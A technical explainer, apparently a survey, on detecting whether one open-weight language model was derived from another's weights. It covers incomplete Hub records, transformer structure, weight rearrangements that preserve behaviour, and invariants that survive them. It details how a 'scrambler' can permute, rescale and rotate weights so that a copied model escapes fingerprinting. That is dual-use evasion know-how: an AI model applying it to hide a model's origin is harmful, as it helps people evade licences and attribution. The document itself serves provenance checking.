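# Tracing derivatives of open-weight models when the weights can be rearranged without changing behaviour

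## Why a model's parentage is in doubt and what counts as a derivative

An open-weight model is a neural network whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. The weights are numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the file can run the model, change it and publish the result under a new name. Most of this sharing happens on the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts models and data sets. Open-weight models can have different licences, and their training data may or may not be available. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the Hub's download records in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

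Tracing a derivative means establishing whether the makers of one model started from the weights of another. An examiner compares a reference model, the known possible ancestor, with a suspect model, whose origin is in question. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two situations that call for tracing, leaks and broken licences. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and the chief executive of the French developer Mistral later confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner. The same year, the team behind Llama3-V released a model derived from another group's MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without proper attribution, then admitted the violation and withdrew it. Ancestry also matters apart from questions of property. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*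 (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a descendant implicitly inherits its ancestors' training data, and that a known bias in an ancestor may also be present in its descendants.

### How people make new models from old ones

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller or more specialised body of data, which changes its weights. A low-rank adapter serves the same purpose with fewer resources. The developer leaves a weight matrix W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. The developer can then publish either the adapter alone or a complete model with BA added into W.

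Pruning deletes weights one at a time (by setting them to zero) or in whole units and layers. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which reduced the number of layers from 32 to 28. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), the report on a tool for checking lineage, mentions a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B that takes up 4.4 GB, compared with roughly 15 GB for a model of that size at ordinary precision.

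Merging combines two or more models into one, and most methods do this by taking something close to a weighted average of their corresponding matrices. Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. This copies the teacher's behaviour without necessarily copying any of its weights.

These operations are routine, and people chain them. Llemma, a model for mathematics, is a fine-tune of CodeLlama, which is a fine-tune of Llama 2. In the graph that Horwitz and colleagues built from Hub records, the connected family around Mistral-7B had about 17,500 members. Longpre and colleagues describe a layer of intermediaries who quantize, adapt and repackage other developers' models. One of these intermediaries, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek, the leading original developer,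 accounted for 9.6%.

### Why the record is incomplete

According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, an uploader can record a model's parentage on the Hub in the base_model field of its model card, the descriptive file that accompanies the model. The field takes one parent or, for a merge, a list of them. The Hub then infers whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge, unless the uploader specifies the relation. Bin Adil and Aamir call the field optional and unverified, and say the graph of which models were fine-tuned from which rests almost entirely on the honour system.

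That system now has to cover a great many models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) collected 2,942,466 public model records from the Hub, 1,145,805 of them dated from 2025.

About 70% of the models on the Hub document no parentage. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found a base_model tag on 568,496 of the 1,922,385 models that the Hub held in August 2025, or 29.6%. Horwitz and colleagues likewise report that fewer than 30% of models specify a parent. Bin Adil and Aamir cite Horwitz and colleagues for a figure of "over 60%" without documented parentage, but this understates the share, because the 60% in the original refers to models with no card at all. Some untagged models are derivatives with a missing parent, while others were trained from scratch and have no base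 model to declare. How the 1.35 million untagged models divide between the two is unknown.

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, a 2024 analysis of over 800,000 Hub models, found that about 60% had either no model card or a card without useful information about the model's origins. Many of the remaining cards named the root of the family but not the immediate parent. From a manual check of 500 cards, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones gave the parent. That is at most 165,000 models, or about a fifth of the total.

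The gap lies mostly among obscure models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 99.6% of the 500 most-downloaded models have a card, though the quality varies widely. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, found that licences tend to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones from a model to its derivatives. An examiner who reads only the latest card may therefore find looser terms than the original developer set.

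Even a complete model card is only the uploader's statement. Thakur and Khoury (2026) note in *Training Leaves Traces* that such records are reliable only if the distributor is honest, and that anyone who redistributes a model can falsify them.

File hashes do not reliably identify derivatives either. A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from every byte of a file, so a matching hash is excellent evidence that two files are identical. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Fine-tuned, pruned and quantized copies therefore all fail the comparison, and even a change of format can cause a mismatch. Bin Adil and Aamir mention that the usual converter to GGUF, a common format for running models on personal computers, reorders rows in two of the attention matrices of Llama-type models. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can go further and rearrange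 weights throughout the model without changing its behaviour.

### Descent as inheritance of weights

Before training, developers fill a model's weight matrices with random numbers, which training then adjusts step by step. A derivative, or descendant, is a model whose starting weights came wholly or partly from another model. Models are independent if they started from separate random weights.

Nothing else makes a model a derivative. OpenLLaMA is not a descendant of Llama, because its developers trained it independently, although its matrices have the same shapes as Llama's. Sharing training data does not make one model a derivative of another either. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two models with the same architecture on the same data set, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data, and they count the two as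 independent. Names are also a poor guide. They list vicuna-7b-v1.5 as a fine-tune of Llama 2, but vicuna-7b-v1.1 as independent of Llama 2, because it comes from the first Llama.

A student distilled into freshly initialized weights is therefore not a descendant of its teacher. Thakur and Khoury apply this even to a student that reproduces the teacher's outputs perfectly. But a model described as "distilled" can still be a derivative. Zhu and colleagues list distilgpt2 among the models that are not independent of gpt2. A student is a derivative if its makers start from some of the teacher's layers, whatever they do to it afterwards.

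This definition is narrower than the everyday sense of copying. A developer may have a real grievance if someone distils their model, but comparing weights cannot support it, because the teacher and student share no weights. The narrow definition makes derivation a question of fact about how a model was made, which an examiner can test without deciding how much resemblance is too much.

A model can also derive only partly from another. A merged model combines the weights of its parents, and a developer can take some layers from an existing model and train the rest from scratch.

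### Four separate questions

Disputes over a model's origin tend to run together questions that need different evidence.

The easiest question to test is whether two models are related at all. Zhu and colleagues test this statistically, starting from the assumption that the two sets of weights are independent and looking for evidence strong enough to reject it. Rejection does not establish that either model descends from the other. Two fine-tunes of Llama 2, for example, are related through their common parent even if neither team ever used the other's model.

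It is harder to determine which model came first. Thakur and Khoury's similarity score is the same whichever model the examiner takes as the reference, so it cannot show which was derived from the other, and they leave that question to outside records. Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation that their tests do not distinguish a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor.

A derivative may inherit only some parts of its parent. StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a model with a hybrid architecture, takes only some of its layers from Mistral-7B. Zhu and colleagues tested matrices one at a time and found signs of sharing in the embedding layer and some of the attention matrices. They also worked out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B its pruned descendants had kept. A single score for the whole model would not show which parts were inherited, and averaging could hide a small inherited part.

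Examining a model's weights cannot settle who owns it, because ownership is a legal question. Mistral, for example, built Miqu, and someone at one of its customers leaked it. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights that Miqu is not independent of Meta's Llama 2-70B. That finding is solid, but what Mistral owed Meta and what rights a person gained by downloading the leaked file depend on licences and contracts.

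### What the examiner can see

An examiner with white-box access can inspect all of a model's parameters, its architecture, its intermediate results and its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the weights (*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). With black-box access, the examiner can only send queries and observe the replies, sometimes with the probabilities the model assigned to them.

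The examiner's access to the suspect model usually depends on how it was released. If its makers released the weights, the examiner can download them, but if they offer the model only as a service, the examiner can see only its replies, even when the reference model is open to inspection.

Much of the research concerns fingerprints, quantities that an examiner computes from an existing model and uses to recognise its derivatives. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), which proposes a black-box fingerprint, acknowledges that white-box methods, which use the model's parameters, are markedly more reliable, because parameters are stable while outputs vary from one query to the next. However, *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* found that white-box methods designed for text models were poor at identifying models that also handle images.

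### One transformer layer

Nearly all these models are transformers, and the methods for comparing them use particular matrices inside them. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding matrix $E$ has one row of $d$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. A token's row becomes the first value of the residual stream $x$, a vector of length $d$ that every layer reads from and adds to.

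A layer makes two additions to $x$, and before each it brings the vector to a standard size. Most recent open-weight models do so with RMSNorm, which divides $x$ by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number:

$$n = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and the vector $\gamma$ is the RMSNorm gain. (In practice a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero.)

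The first addition comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. At each position the layer computes a query $W_Q n$, a key $W_K n$ and a value $W_V n$, and splits each among the attention heads. Each head scores the current query against the keys at the current and earlier positions, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses these to take a weighted average of the values. The matrix $W_O$ combines the heads' outputs into a vector of length $d$, which the layer adds to $x$.

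The second addition comes from a gated multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The layer normalises the updated $x$ with another gain vector to get a new $n$, and then computes

$$x \leftarrow x + D\big(\sigma(Gn) \odot (Un)\big)$$

The gate matrix $G$ and the up matrix $U$ each have $h$ rows and $d$ columns, and the down matrix $D$ has $d$ rows and $h$ columns. The function $\sigma$ is fixed and acts on each coordinate separately. In Llama 3.1-8B, $h$ is 14,336. Some older models, such as GPT-2, have a plain MLP with two matrices and no gate.

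Thakur and Khoury write both additions as $x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + F_\ell(x_\ell)$, where $\ell$ counts the steps and $F_\ell(x_\ell)$ is what step $\ell$ computes. After the last layer, the model normalises $x$ once more, multiplies it by an output matrix (in some models $E$ again) and converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

Each of the $h$ hidden units in the MLP consists of one row of $G$, the matching row of $U$ and the matching column of $D$. The MLP's output is the sum of the units' contributions, so reordering the units doesn't change it.

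## Weight changes that leave a model's behaviour unchanged

Function-preserving changes alter a model's weights but leave its output the same for every input, apart from rounding. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP is one of several such changes. Scrambling a model means applying them so that its weights no longer look like their source. This requires only arithmetic on the published file, without data or training. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a fingerprint for language models, points out that such edits also leave no trace in the model's source code.

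A scrambler alters one matrix, which changes an intermediate result, and then alters a later matrix to cancel that change. The operation between the two matrices determines which alterations can be cancelled. A weighted average allows almost any alteration, while an activation function allows very few. A scrambler can also combine these changes freely, because changes that each preserve the model's behaviour still preserve it when made one after another.

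There may be more changes that preserve behaviour than those already known. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) characterises the full set for plain multi-head attention but leaves the whole transformer block to future work. Zhu and colleagues say their list of six may not be exhaustive.

### Hidden units of the MLP

A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and each column, and multiplying a vector by it reorders the vector's coordinates. To reorder the hidden units, the scrambler replaces $G$ and $U$ by $PG$ and $PU$, which reorders their rows, and $D$ by $DP^\top$, which reorders its columns to match. Since the activation function $\sigma$ acts coordinate by coordinate, the reordering can come before or after it:

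$$DP^\top\big(\sigma(PGn)\odot(PUn)\big)=DP^\top P\big(\sigma(Gn)\odot(Un)\big)=D\big(\sigma(Gn)\odot(Un)\big)$$

The last step holds because $P^\top$ undoes $P$. The argument works for any activation function and for both plain and gated MLPs. If the hidden units have biases, the biases move with the units.

Two hidden units are enough to show what this does to a direct comparison of weights. Consider the plain MLP $D\,\mathrm{relu}(Ux)$, where relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and

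$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $x=(1,1)$, the hidden units have the values 3 and 2, and the output is $2\cdot3+1\cdot2=8$. Swapping the units gives

$$U'=\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad D'=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The hidden values are now 2 and 3, and the output is $1\cdot2+2\cdot3=8$ again. The two versions give the same output for every input because both compute $2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+2x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(3x_1-x_2)$.

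A common way to compare two lists of numbers is their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 if the lists are identical. The weights form the list $(1,2,3,-1,2,1)$ before the swap and $(3,-1,1,2,1,2)$ after it. The dot product of these lists is 6 and each has squared length 20, so their cosine similarity is only $6/20=0.3$, even though the swap leaves the function unchanged.

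The effect is stronger in real models. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of the chat version of Llama 2-7B, its weight cosine with the base model dropped by 0.993. Each of the model's 32 layers has 11,008 hidden units, which can be arranged in $11{,}008!$ different orders, or roughly $10^{39{,}700}$, and the scrambler can choose a separate order for each layer. An examiner therefore can't feasibly try every order, and has to work out the right one from the weights or use a comparison that doesn't depend on it.

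Whether the scrambler can rescale hidden units without changing the output depends on the activation function. In a plain ReLU network, it can multiply a row of $U$ by any positive number $c$ and divide the matching column of $D$ by $c$, because $\mathrm{relu}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$. In the two-unit example, changing the first row of $U$ to $(10,20)$ and the first entry of $D$ to 0.2 still gives 8 for the input $(1,1)$. A negative $c$ would change the function, because $\mathrm{relu}(-z)$ is not $-\mathrm{relu}(z)$.

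GELU, the smoother activation function in GPT-2, does not scale in this way. GELU(1) is about 0.841, while GELU(2) is about 1.954, more than twice as much. Thakur and Khoury therefore tested rescaling on their ReLU-type networks but not on GPT-2. For adapters that rescale a model's internal values, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that the activation function similarly determines whether the rescaling can be folded into the preceding weights.

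In a gated MLP, however, rescaling is possible whatever the activation function, because $D(\sigma(Gn)\odot(Un))$ applies $\sigma$ only to $Gn$ and then multiplies the result by $Un$. The scrambler can multiply row $i$ of $U$ by any non-zero $c_i$, positive or negative, and column $i$ of $D$ by $1/c_i$. Zhu and colleagues use one constant per layer, but each hidden unit can have its own. With SiLU, the usual gate activation in Llama-type models, rescaling a row of $G$ would change the output, so the changes to hidden units can only reorder the rows of $G$.

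Changing only the weights is not enough to mix the hidden units by a rotation. The matrix $D$ could undo a rotation of the hidden values, but the rotation would have to happen after $\sigma$, and $G$ and $U$ act before $\sigma$. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a paper on quantization, notes that the weights cannot fully absorb such a rotation. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024), another quantization method, rotates the hidden values by adding an operation to the model just before $D$. A scrambler who did this would have to publish altered code, which an examiner could read.

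### Attention heads

Attention gives a scrambler more freedom, because no activation function separates the values from the output matrix $W_O$. Let $W_V^h$ be the rows of $W_V$ that belong to head $h$, let $W_O^h$ be the matching columns of $W_O$, and let $p_j$ be the proportion that the head assigns to position $j$. The head adds to the residual stream

$$W_O^h\sum_j p_j\,W_V^h n_j=\sum_j p_j\,\big(W_O^hW_V^h\big)n_j$$

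The two matrices affect the result only through their product, $W_O^hW_V^h$. The scrambler can therefore pick any invertible matrix $C$ and replace $W_V^h$ with $CW_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ with $W_O^hC^{-1}$. For a head 128 coordinates wide, $C$ has 16,384 entries, and almost any choice of them gives an invertible matrix.

The factors of a low-rank adapter can also be altered without affecting the model's behaviour, as Li and colleagues describe. Replacing $B$ by $Bg^{-1}$ and $A$ by $gA$, for any invertible $g$, leaves $BA$ unchanged. Two adapter files can therefore look unrelated while making the same change to a model. Once the developer has added $BA$ to $W$, the merged weights are the same for every choice of $g$.

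A scrambler can also reorder whole heads, since the model adds up their contributions. The 2025 survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* lists both this reordering and the invertible changes inside each head. In many recent models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. According to *GaugeQuant*, all the heads in a group must then use the same $C$. The scrambler can reorder the groups, and the query heads within a group, but cannot move a query head to another group.

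Each attention score comes from the dot product of a query and a key, $(W_Qn_i)^\top(W_Kn_j)$. If no other operation is applied to the query or key before the dot product, a scrambler can replace $W_Q$ by $CW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $(C^{-1})^\top W_K$, again for any invertible $C$ within a head, without changing any attention score. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) call such changes to queries, keys, values and outputs, made together, a linear mapping attack. The change to queries and keys works on models such as GPT-2, which add position information to the token embeddings at the start.

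Most recent models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead, and this greatly reduces the freedom. RoPE divides a head's coordinates into pairs and treats each pair as a plane. It turns each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each plane. Writing $\Theta_t$ for the combined rotation at position $t$, the score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ is

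$$(\Theta_tW_Qn_t)^\top(\Theta_sW_Kn_s)=n_t^\top W_Q^\top\,\Theta_{s-t}\,W_Kn_s$$

A rotation $\Theta_\tau$, which depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, now stands between $W_Q$ and $W_K$. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) shows that multiplying $W_Q$ by $C$ and $W_K$ by $C'$ preserves every score if and only if $C^\top\Theta_\tau C'=\Theta_\tau$ for every distance $\tau$. At distance zero there is no rotation, so $C'$ must be $(C^{-1})^\top$, as before. At the other distances, $C$ must also commute with the rotation, meaning that the two can be applied in either order with the same result. If all the planes turn at different speeds, the only matrices that do this rotate and stretch each plane separately. The keys then turn by the same angles as the queries and shrink where the queries stretch.

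A head 128 wide has 64 planes, so the scrambler can choose 64 angles and 64 scales, or 128 numbers instead of 16,384. *FPTQuant* (2025) proves that these changes preserve the scores and that reflections do not, because a reflection followed by a rotation differs from the same rotation followed by the reflection. A scrambler therefore cannot flip the sign of a single query coordinate, but can flip both coordinates of a plane, which is a half-turn. Swapping two planes also changes the scores, because the planes turn at different speeds. As an example of a permitted rotation, Zeng and colleagues multiply the queries and keys by $\Theta_k$, which has the same effect as moving every token $k$ places along and so leaves the distances between tokens unchanged.

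Papers differ on how large this family is. *GaugeQuant*, Zeng and colleagues and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) mention only the rotations, not the scales. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) uses a block-diagonal matrix to stay compatible with RoPE, but each block must also be a scaled rotation. Zhang and colleagues allow any invertible $C$, although they test their fingerprint on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which both use RoPE. Their fingerprint remains valid because one that survives every invertible change also survives the smaller set that RoPE permits. Zhu and colleagues list arbitrary rotations of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ among the changes that preserve behaviour, but their proof leaves out RoPE. In a Llama-type model, this is true only of those rotations that stay within RoPE's planes.

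### Reordering, flipping and scaling the residual stream

Changes to hidden units and heads each stay within one layer, but a change to the residual stream must be made throughout the model, because all layers share the vector $x$. If the scrambler replaces $x$ with $Rx$ for some matrix $R$, each layer must add $RF(x)$ instead of $F(x)$, so that the sum is $R(x+F(x))$. The matrices that write to the stream, $W_O$ and $D$, therefore become $RW_O$ and $RD$. The matrices that read from it, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $G$ and $U$, have to undo $R$.

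The same $R$ must be used from the embedding to the output matrix. Using a different $R$ for each layer requires multiplying by extra transition matrices on the path that carries $x$ from layer to layer. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) use these matrices to prune models in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, which takes some extra storage and computation. The ordinary architecture has no transition matrices, so they would stand out in a suspect model.

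If $R$ is a permutation, the scrambler reorders the columns of $E$ and of every reading matrix, the rows of every writing matrix, the RMSNorm gains and the columns of the output matrix. Reordering a vector does not change its root-mean-square size, so the normalisation works as before. The residual stream of Llama 2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, which can be ordered in about $10^{13{,}000}$ ways. Flipping the signs of coordinates also preserves the root-mean-square size, because a number and its negative have the same square. There are $2^{4096}$ (about $10^{1233}$) ways to choose which coordinates to flip.

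The scrambler can also multiply the whole stream by a constant $c$, since RMSNorm divides the scale out again. Zeng and colleagues point out that the tiny constant under the root in RMSNorm must then be multiplied by $c^2$, or the result changes slightly.

*Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) adds a reordering of the vocabulary, which permutes the rows of $E$. The scrambler also has to reorder the rows of the output matrix and renumber the tokens in the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens. An examiner can easily reverse this using the tokens' text to match them.

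An adapter trained for the original model will not work on the scrambled copy, because its matrices still use the old coordinates. Merging the copy with an unscrambled relative would average weights that no longer correspond. A scrambler who wants to use the adapter or merge the models first has to apply the changes made to the copy to the adapter or the relative as well.

### Whether a rotation can pass RMSNorm

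Permutations and sign flips are special cases of orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Papers in this area usually call them rotations, even when they include reflections. Published papers contradict one another on whether a scrambler can apply a general rotation to the residual stream.

Zeng and colleagues prove that scaling, permutation and sign flips can pass through an RMSNorm with a learned gain, and argue that other rotations generally cannot. Thakur and Khoury likewise say that rotating the residual stream changes what models such as Llama and Mistral compute, because their gains differ between coordinates. By contrast, *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), which presents a pruning method, proves that any rotation can pass through an RMSNorm. *QuaRot* builds on this theorem, and Zhu and colleagues prove a version for Llama-type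 models that includes the gains.

The general rotation does pass. Let $\hat{x}$ be $x$ divided by its root-mean-square size, let $\Gamma$ be the diagonal matrix with the gains $\gamma$ on its diagonal, and let $W$ be any matrix that reads from the stream. For an orthogonal matrix $R$:

$$\begin{aligned}
W(\gamma\odot\hat{x})&=(W\Gamma)\,\hat{x}\\
\widehat{Rx}&=R\hat{x}\\
(W\Gamma R^\top)\,\widehat{Rx}&=W\Gamma R^\top R\hat{x}=W\Gamma\hat{x}
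\end{aligned}$$

The first line is gain folding. Multiplying by the gain and then by $W$ is the same as multiplying by the single matrix $W\Gamma$, so the scrambler can store $W\Gamma$ and set every gain to 1. The second line holds because a rotation does not change the length of $x$, so RMSNorm still divides by the same number. In the third line, applying the new matrix $W\Gamma R^\top$ to the rotated vector gives the same output as $W$ gave in the original model.

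Gains that all equal 1 might look suspicious, but the scrambler does not have to leave them that way. Zhu and colleagues replace them with arbitrary non-zero numbers $\gamma'$ and divide the columns of the next matrices by the same numbers. With $\Gamma'$ as the diagonal matrix of the new gains, the complete set of replacements is:

| Part of the model | Original | Rotated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | $E$ | $ER^\top$ |
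| Each RMSNorm gain | $\gamma$ | any $\gamma'$ without zeros |
| Matrices that read from the stream ($W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $G$, $U$) | $W$ | $W\Gamma R^\top\Gamma'^{-1}$ |
| Matrices that write to the stream ($W_O$, $D$) | $W$ | $RW$ |
| Output matrix $O$, after the final gain | $O$ | $O\Gamma R^\top\Gamma'^{-1}$ |

In each row, $\Gamma$ and $\Gamma'$ belong to the normalisation just before the matrix. The copy has the same architecture and matrix shapes as the original.

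The papers disagree because they make different assumptions about the gain. Zeng and colleagues require RMSNorm's output in the scrambled model to be $R$ times its output in the original, before the next matrix acts. This means that $\Gamma'R=R\Gamma$, or equivalently that $R\Gamma R^\top$ is diagonal. If all the gains differ, only permutations and sign flips satisfy this. They derive the requirement from a correct proposition, that a change passes through a component if it commutes with every step inside it. But that condition is sufficient, not necessary, because a later step can correct for what an earlier one altered, as the next matrix does here.

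Two coordinates show the difference. Take gains of 1 and 3 and let $R$ be a turn of 45 degrees. Then

$$R\Gamma R^\top=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is not diagonal, so gains cannot reproduce it, because each gain multiplies only one coordinate. The next matrix can mix coordinates, so it can absorb this one. If $W=(1,1)$ and $x=(3,1)$, the original gives $6/\sqrt5$. In the rotated copy, the gains are 1, the stream is $(\sqrt2,2\sqrt2)$ and the new matrix is $(-\sqrt2,2\sqrt2)$, which also gives $6/\sqrt5$.

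Thakur and Khoury assume that the gain stays where the developer put it. They acknowledge that the gain does not prevent the rotation if it is the same for every coordinate, but they call this non-standard and say they know of no widely deployed models without a learned gain. That is true of models as released, but a scrambler can fold the gains of any RMSNorm model into the adjacent weights, making them all equal. A scrambler can therefore apply the rotation to Llama and Mistral, and by Thakur and Khoury's own account their similarity score then fails.

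*SliceGPT* defines RMSNorm as division by the vector's length, without a gain, and first absorbs any gain into the neighbouring matrices. *QuaRot* states that the theorem applies as long as the normalisation does no rescaling of its own. Some of the conflict therefore arises because two different operations are called RMSNorm. The scrambled file still behaves like the original, which is what matters to an examiner.

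Models that use $E$ a second time as their output matrix are a partial exception. After the rotation, the embedding is $ER^\top$ and the output matrix is $E\Gamma R^\top\Gamma'^{-1}$, where $\Gamma$ holds the final gains. The two are equal only if $R\Gamma R^\top$ is diagonal, which is the condition of Zeng and colleagues. The scrambler can store two separate matrices instead, but this makes the file larger and requires changing the model's settings, which the examiner could notice.

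Zhu and colleagues also tested the rotation on two fine-tunes of Llama 2-7B. They measured how far each fine-tune's outputs diverged from those of Llama 2-7B, on a logarithmic scale, before and after rotating the fine-tune. The value was −10.874 both times for vicuna-7b-v1.5 and −12.101 both times for Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b. A rotated copy of Llama 2-7B showed no measurable divergence from the original.

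Engineers now rely on the identity for reasons unrelated to concealment. *QuaRot* rotates models to spread out unusually large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream, which are hard to store in four bits. Thrash and colleagues rotate Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 models to find directions they can delete. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, treats the same property as an established feature of transformers. Rotated weights alone are therefore not evidence of bad faith, since whoever made the suspect model may only have wanted a smaller or faster copy.

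A permutation reorders the numbers in a matrix without changing them, and there are only finitely many permutations. A rotation of 4,096 coordinates has $4{,}096\cdot4{,}095/2$, or about 8.4 million, continuously adjustable angles. It replaces nearly every number in the matrices it touches with a mixture of others, so sorting the numbers or looking for familiar values will not reveal the rotation.

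### Models with LayerNorm

GPT-2 and some other models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a gain and adds a learned offset. Folding removes the gain as before, and the scrambler can convert the offset, which is a constant, to the new coordinates. The gain and offset therefore don't prevent a rotation, although Thakur and Khoury again say that they do. Subtracting the mean is a separate obstacle, because a general rotation changes the mean.

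*SliceGPT* removes the obstacle by moving the subtraction to an earlier point. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the matrix

$$M=I-\tfrac1d\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of $d$ ones. The method multiplies the embeddings and the output of every writing matrix by $M$, so that everything entering the stream already has mean zero. LayerNorm then has nothing left to subtract, the standard deviation equals the root-mean-square size, and the model can use RMSNorm instead. After that any rotation is possible. The converted model computes the same function, but it is no longer a standard GPT-2, because it uses a different normalisation.

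A scrambler who wants to keep LayerNorm has slightly less choice. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that the permitted rotations are those that leave the vector of ones where it is. The mean of $x$ is its dot product with that vector, divided by $d$, so such a rotation preserves the mean as well as the length. The restriction costs very little. The smallest GPT-2 has a residual stream of 768 coordinates, and the number of adjustable angles falls from 294,528 to 293,761. (GPT-2 uses its embedding matrix again at the output, so the scrambler also has to store the two separately unless the final gains allow otherwise.)

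### What rounding does to the identities

These identities are mathematically exact, but a computer stores each weight with limited precision. Sign flips cause no rounding in the stored weights, and neither does multiplication by a power of two, unless the result is too large or too small for the format. Permutations move the weights without altering their values, but the output can still change in its last digits, because the computer may add the same terms in a different order and rounding makes the sum depend on that order.

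Other scales, and almost all rotations, produce numbers that must be rounded before storage. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding can change a weight by up to about 0.4% of its value. For this reason, *QuaRot* modifies the weights in full precision, and Ashkboos and colleagues say the output stays the same "assuming sufficient precision". Thakur and Khoury multiplied hidden units by factors between 0.1 and 10 and accepted a scrambled copy only if its outputs differed from the original's by at most $10^{-4}$. An examiner who compares outputs to check for scrambling should also allow a small difference, because requiring identical digits would miss genuine copies.

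Four-bit models are harder to scramble without a visible effect. Their weights can take only a few values, usually with one scale shared by a group of neighbouring weights. A rotated weight will seldom land on one of those values, so the scrambler has to convert the model to higher precision, rotate it and quantize it again, which adds new errors to the old ones. Scrambling the 16-bit original before quantizing it is easier. The examiner's file then differs from the reference model by a rotation that is exact in principle and a rounding error that no later step can undo.

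## Comparing quantities that the changes cannot alter

An invariant is a quantity that a given function-preserving change cannot alter. An examiner can compute the same invariant for the reference model and the suspect model and compare the results directly, without knowing whether or how anyone scrambled the suspect model. Most published invariants come from products of weight matrices, chosen so that the scrambling of one matrix cancels the scrambling of the next.

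### Where the scrambling cancels

Take the two-unit MLP again and multiply its two matrices, before and after swapping the units:

$$DU=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad D'U'=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The swap reduced the cosine similarity of the weights to 0.3, but the product is the same. Multiplying the first row of $U$ by 10 and dividing the first entry of $D$ by 10 also gives $(5,3)$. For any permutation $P$ and any diagonal matrix $C$ of non-zero factors,

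$$(DP^\top)(PU)=DU,\qquad (DC^{-1})(CU)=DU$$

The product omits the activation function, so it does not describe what the MLP computes. For the input $(0,1)$, the MLP gives 4, while $DUx$ is 3. A different MLP, $5\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+3\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$, has the same product. This loss of information matters little in a real model. In one layer of Llama 2-7B, $D$ and $U$ contain about 90 million numbers and $DU$ contains 16.8 million, which is still far too many for two unrelated models to match by accident.

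A matrix product sums over the coordinates between its factors, so a change to those coordinates in one factor cancels if the next factor compensates for it. Changes to the coordinates at either end of the product remain. For example, $DU$, the down-projection matrix times the up-projection matrix, sums over the hidden units and has both ends in the residual stream. Reordering or rescaling the hidden units doesn't affect it, but reordering the residual stream does. The published methods differ mainly in which coordinates are at the ends of their products and how they handle changes to those coordinates.

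### Products that end at tokens

Zeng (2023), in *HuRef*, extended the products until both ends were tokens. Zhu and colleagues, who later re-examined the method, label its three products for each layer as follows:

$$M_a=EW_Q^\top W_KE^\top,\qquad M_b=EW_V^\top W_O^\top E^\top,\qquad M_f=EG^\top D^\top E^\top$$

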